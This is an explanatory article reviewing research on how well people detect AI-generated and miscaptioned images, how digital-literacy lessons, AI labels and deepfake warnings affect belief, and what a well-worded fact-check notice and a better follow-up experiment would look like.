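However, a portrait is an unusually easy test, and few false rumours depend on a plain portrait of a stranger. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) used a wider range of pictures, including AI-made ones that had gone viral. People who received no training recognised 61% of the AI-made pictures and called 16% of the real photographs fake.

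At those rates, if 5% of the pictures in someone's feed were AI-made, only about 17% of the pictures they called fake would be AI-made. Participants in such experiments also know that some pictures are fake, while someone scrolling through a feed may not be looking for fakes.

### Lessons in spotting fakes

Geissler and colleagues then tested whether a short lesson helps. They divided 1,200 Americans into six groups, gave five of them different lessons, and gave the sixth none. One group read five tips on signs such as odd hands and impossible shadows, and another read the same tips with an example picture for each. Of the other three, one played a game of finding errors, one practised with feedback, and one read about how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 pictures, 10 of them AI-made, and did so again with new pictures two weeks later.

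Only the two sets of tips helped. The last column of the table applies the same 5% assumption as above.

| Group | AI-made pictures recognised | Real photographs accepted | AI-made pictures recognised two weeks later | "Fake" verdicts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 17% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 18% |
| Tips with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 16% |

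The tips with pictures raised recognition by 13 points, but two weeks later the remaining lead of about 5 points could have been due to chance. The group that saw these tips also accepted 4 points fewer real photographs, with a margin of error from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but these results leave that uncertain. If the loss is real, it cancels the benefit in the last column, because real photographs are so much more common than fakes.

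Training on one particular generator can have a larger effect. Guo and colleagues gave 524 people either general training or training on the generator they would be tested on. With the specific training, accuracy on single faces from GPT-5 rose from 82.0% to 93.9%, but with the general training it only rose from 75.1% to 75.7%. General training even lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, from 88.0% to 81.2%, perhaps because it drew attention to flaws that those faces don't have. Five months later, 342 of the participants showed no significant loss of skill. However, readers who see a suspicious picture don't know which generator to suspect.

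Training may also help professionals, as *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found using 47 real photographs and 50 AI-made pictures. But this kind of training doesn't help people spot a false caption, such as the one on the video of the Los Angeles looters.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

A label saves the reader from having to examine the picture. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how people use the information a label gives. In April 2025 they surveyed 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each person read 24 simulated social media posts and answered whether they believed the claim in each one. Half of the posts had AI-made pictures and half had human-made ones, and each half contained six true claims and six false ones.

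One group saw no labels. A second group saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. A third group saw labels with errors, where a third of the AI-made pictures had no label and a third of the human-made ones wrongly had one. The table compares the two groups with labels to the group without.

| Post | How labels changed the share of correct judgements |
|---|---|
| AI-made picture, false claim | Rose |
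| AI-made picture, true claim | Fell |
| Human-made picture, false claim | Fell |
| Human-made picture, true claim | No clear change |

The improvement in the first row was small. People correctly rejected the false claim 84.9% of the time when its AI-made picture was labelled and 82.1% of the time when it was not.

To find out whether people had become better at telling true claims from false ones overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a standard measure from psychology:

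d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, and FA is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0.

The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Because participants were generally sceptical, 0.47 corresponds to believing roughly 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, and 0.41 to roughly 40% and 25%. Labels therefore made people very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

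This result also depends on the mix of posts. Half of the false claims in the experiment had AI-made pictures, but in CONVEX, a collection of misleading posts on X, miscaptioned images outnumber AI-generated ones by more than three to one. On a real platform, the loss in the third row would therefore matter more and the gain in the first row less.

People like labels anyway. About 76% of the participants who had seen them wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not.

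Other kinds of notice have not clearly done better. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2026), in *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation*, tested AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes on 1,018 people in the Netherlands. They measured how credible the false picture seemed and whether people believed the claim. Across climate change and immigration combined, the notices did not differ significantly in effectiveness. For immigration alone, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. This is encouraging, because one would expect these people to resist a correction, but the result comes from only one of the two subjects and needs repeating.

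### When a label is missing or wrong

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people were less willing to believe a true claim when its picture carried an AI label. They may dislike AI pictures, or see no good reason to illustrate real news with one. The team had to create these posts by rewriting the captions of false ones, so the claims may have seemed odd for other reasons, but people found the same posts more believable without the label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled posts also attracted less engagement, which gives people a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

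Labelling some posts can make unlabelled false posts more believable, because readers may assume that the platform has checked the rest. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. The third row of the table is the best evidence for it, because people believed more false claims with human-made pictures once labels appeared on other posts. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi on AI labels for headlines found no such effect, so it may be specific to pictures or depend on how the platform introduces its labels.

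Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer false claims with AI-made pictures when some of the labels were missing. That could be the same effect, or it could just be because fewer people received a warning.

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which becomes easier as people learn how good fakes are. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) came close to testing it. In one experiment, a fictional local official seemed to admit on video that he had taken a bribe. Participants saw either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake of the same scene. Before watching, some read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read only that deepfakes exist.

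People who were falsely warned about a real video leaned towards thinking it was a deepfake. They averaged 0.97 on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), compared with −0.18 for those who had read only the general warning. After the false warning, 66% judged the official guilty because of the real video, compared with 90% of those given no warning. Each group had fewer than 40 people. In a later experiment with a different video, a false warning did not significantly change whether people thought the real recording was fake.

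This is indirect evidence for the liar's dividend, because the false accusation seemed to come from the platform and not from the man it would help. The general warning also lowered people's ratings of the official's guilt, from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it did not convince them that the real video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

A correct warning removed only about 63% of a deepfake's effect. People who saw the fake confession without a warning rated the official's guilt at 2.14 on average, compared with 0.62 for those who had read that it was a deepfake and −0.29 for a control group, for whom background noise covered the confession. Among participants who had read either warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45% still called the official guilty based on it. Some may have treated the story like a film, in which a character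 can be guilty although everyone knows that the film is fiction.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. A deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and here too a warning lowered belief in the accusation without removing it. One explanation they discuss is that a correction can expose the witness as fake without identifying the driver, which leaves the politician as the only suspect readers have heard of. Neither experiment tested the effect of giving another account of what happened.

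### What a useful notice contains

The words "made by AI" tell a reader only that the picture isn't authentic. Each form of visual rumour needs a different explanation.

| Form | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| AI-generated picture | That AI made it, how the checker knows, and whether anyone has confirmed the event |
| Edited picture | What someone changed, ideally with the original beside it |
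| Miscaptioned picture | That the picture is genuine, when and where someone took it, what it shows, and whether the claimed event happened |

Researchers distinguish labels about how a picture was made from labels about the harm it may do, such as "misleading". A harm label could go on all three forms, but it would not show readers which part of the post is wrong. In a study by Epstein and colleagues, reviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people connected "AI generated" with AI but took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead.

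Readers' preference for simply worded explanations is weak evidence that the explanations help them judge pictures. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites a detector's technical explanation in everyday language. Fifteen people used it on ten manipulated pictures each and preferred the simpler version in 65.3% of cases. They found it clearer and easier to understand, and 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Every picture was manipulated, so the test could not show whether people would wrongly reject real ones. The study also did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved, and greater confidence could do harm if it did not.

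LayLens also shows the reader what the original picture might have looked like. An AI tool generates this version, so it isn't evidence of what the camera recorded, but a reader could easily mistake it for the original photograph.

The video captioned "Mass Looting Amid Protests in France!" shows how much the wording of a notice can matter. This would be a bad notice:

> **FAKE VIDEO.** Our AI system has found that this post contains false information.

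The video isn't fake, so a reader who recognises real footage has a reason to distrust the notice. A reader who accepts the notice may conclude that AI made the video or that nobody looted shops in France. There is also nothing to check. A better notice would be:

> **This video is real, but it shows Los Angeles, not France.** Thieves ransacked this Nike store in November 2023. Rioters did loot shops in France in October 2026, but this video does not show it. Compare the 2023 footage: [link]

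The first sentence is enough for someone who reads no further. The true place and date replace the false ones, which fills the kind of gap that Spearing and colleagues describe. The third sentence protects a true belief that the word "fake" might damage. The link leads to the evidence that settled the case, so the explanation is faithful as well as useful. No experiment described here has tested a notice like this one, so its advantage over the bad notice is a reasonable guess.

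### The experiment still missing

Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured belief in the claim but tested only "AI-Generated" labels. Weikmann and colleagues measured belief in both the claim and the picture and tested more kinds of notice, but only on AI-made pictures. It remains untested whether giving a miscaptioned picture's true date and place makes people's beliefs about the event more accurate.

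In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) argue that studies which measure only credibility miss the false beliefs and changes in attitude that a post can cause. In the confession experiments, for example, many people agreed that the video was fake but still thought the man was guilty.

A better experiment would assign people at random to one of four versions of the same posts:

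- the words of the post without the picture;
- the post with its picture and no notice;
- the post with a short label, such as "AI-generated" or "Missing context";
- the post with a full notice, like the better one above.

The text-only group would show how much the picture adds, and whether a notice removes all or only part of that effect. The posts should include genuine pictures with true captions, miscaptioned pictures and AI-made pictures, and some posts of the last two kinds should describe events that really happened. Both groups that see notices should also see some false posts without one, to measure the implied truth effect, and a few genuine posts with a notice added by mistake.

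For each post, participants would say how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that a camera recorded the scene, that the caption describes it correctly, and that the event happened. Researchers should score each answer by how close it is to the truth. If they counted any fall in belief as a success, the bad notice would score well for persuading people that there was no looting in France. A second round two weeks later, without the notices, would show whether people remember the correction or only the picture.

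The experiment would need to be large, because the effects may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many judgements:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 17.9% of people believed a false claim with an unlabelled AI-made picture, compared with 15.1% when the picture had a label. Detecting this difference takes about 2,750 judgements for each version and each kind of post. If each person judged six posts of each kind, a study would need about 460 people per version, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar.
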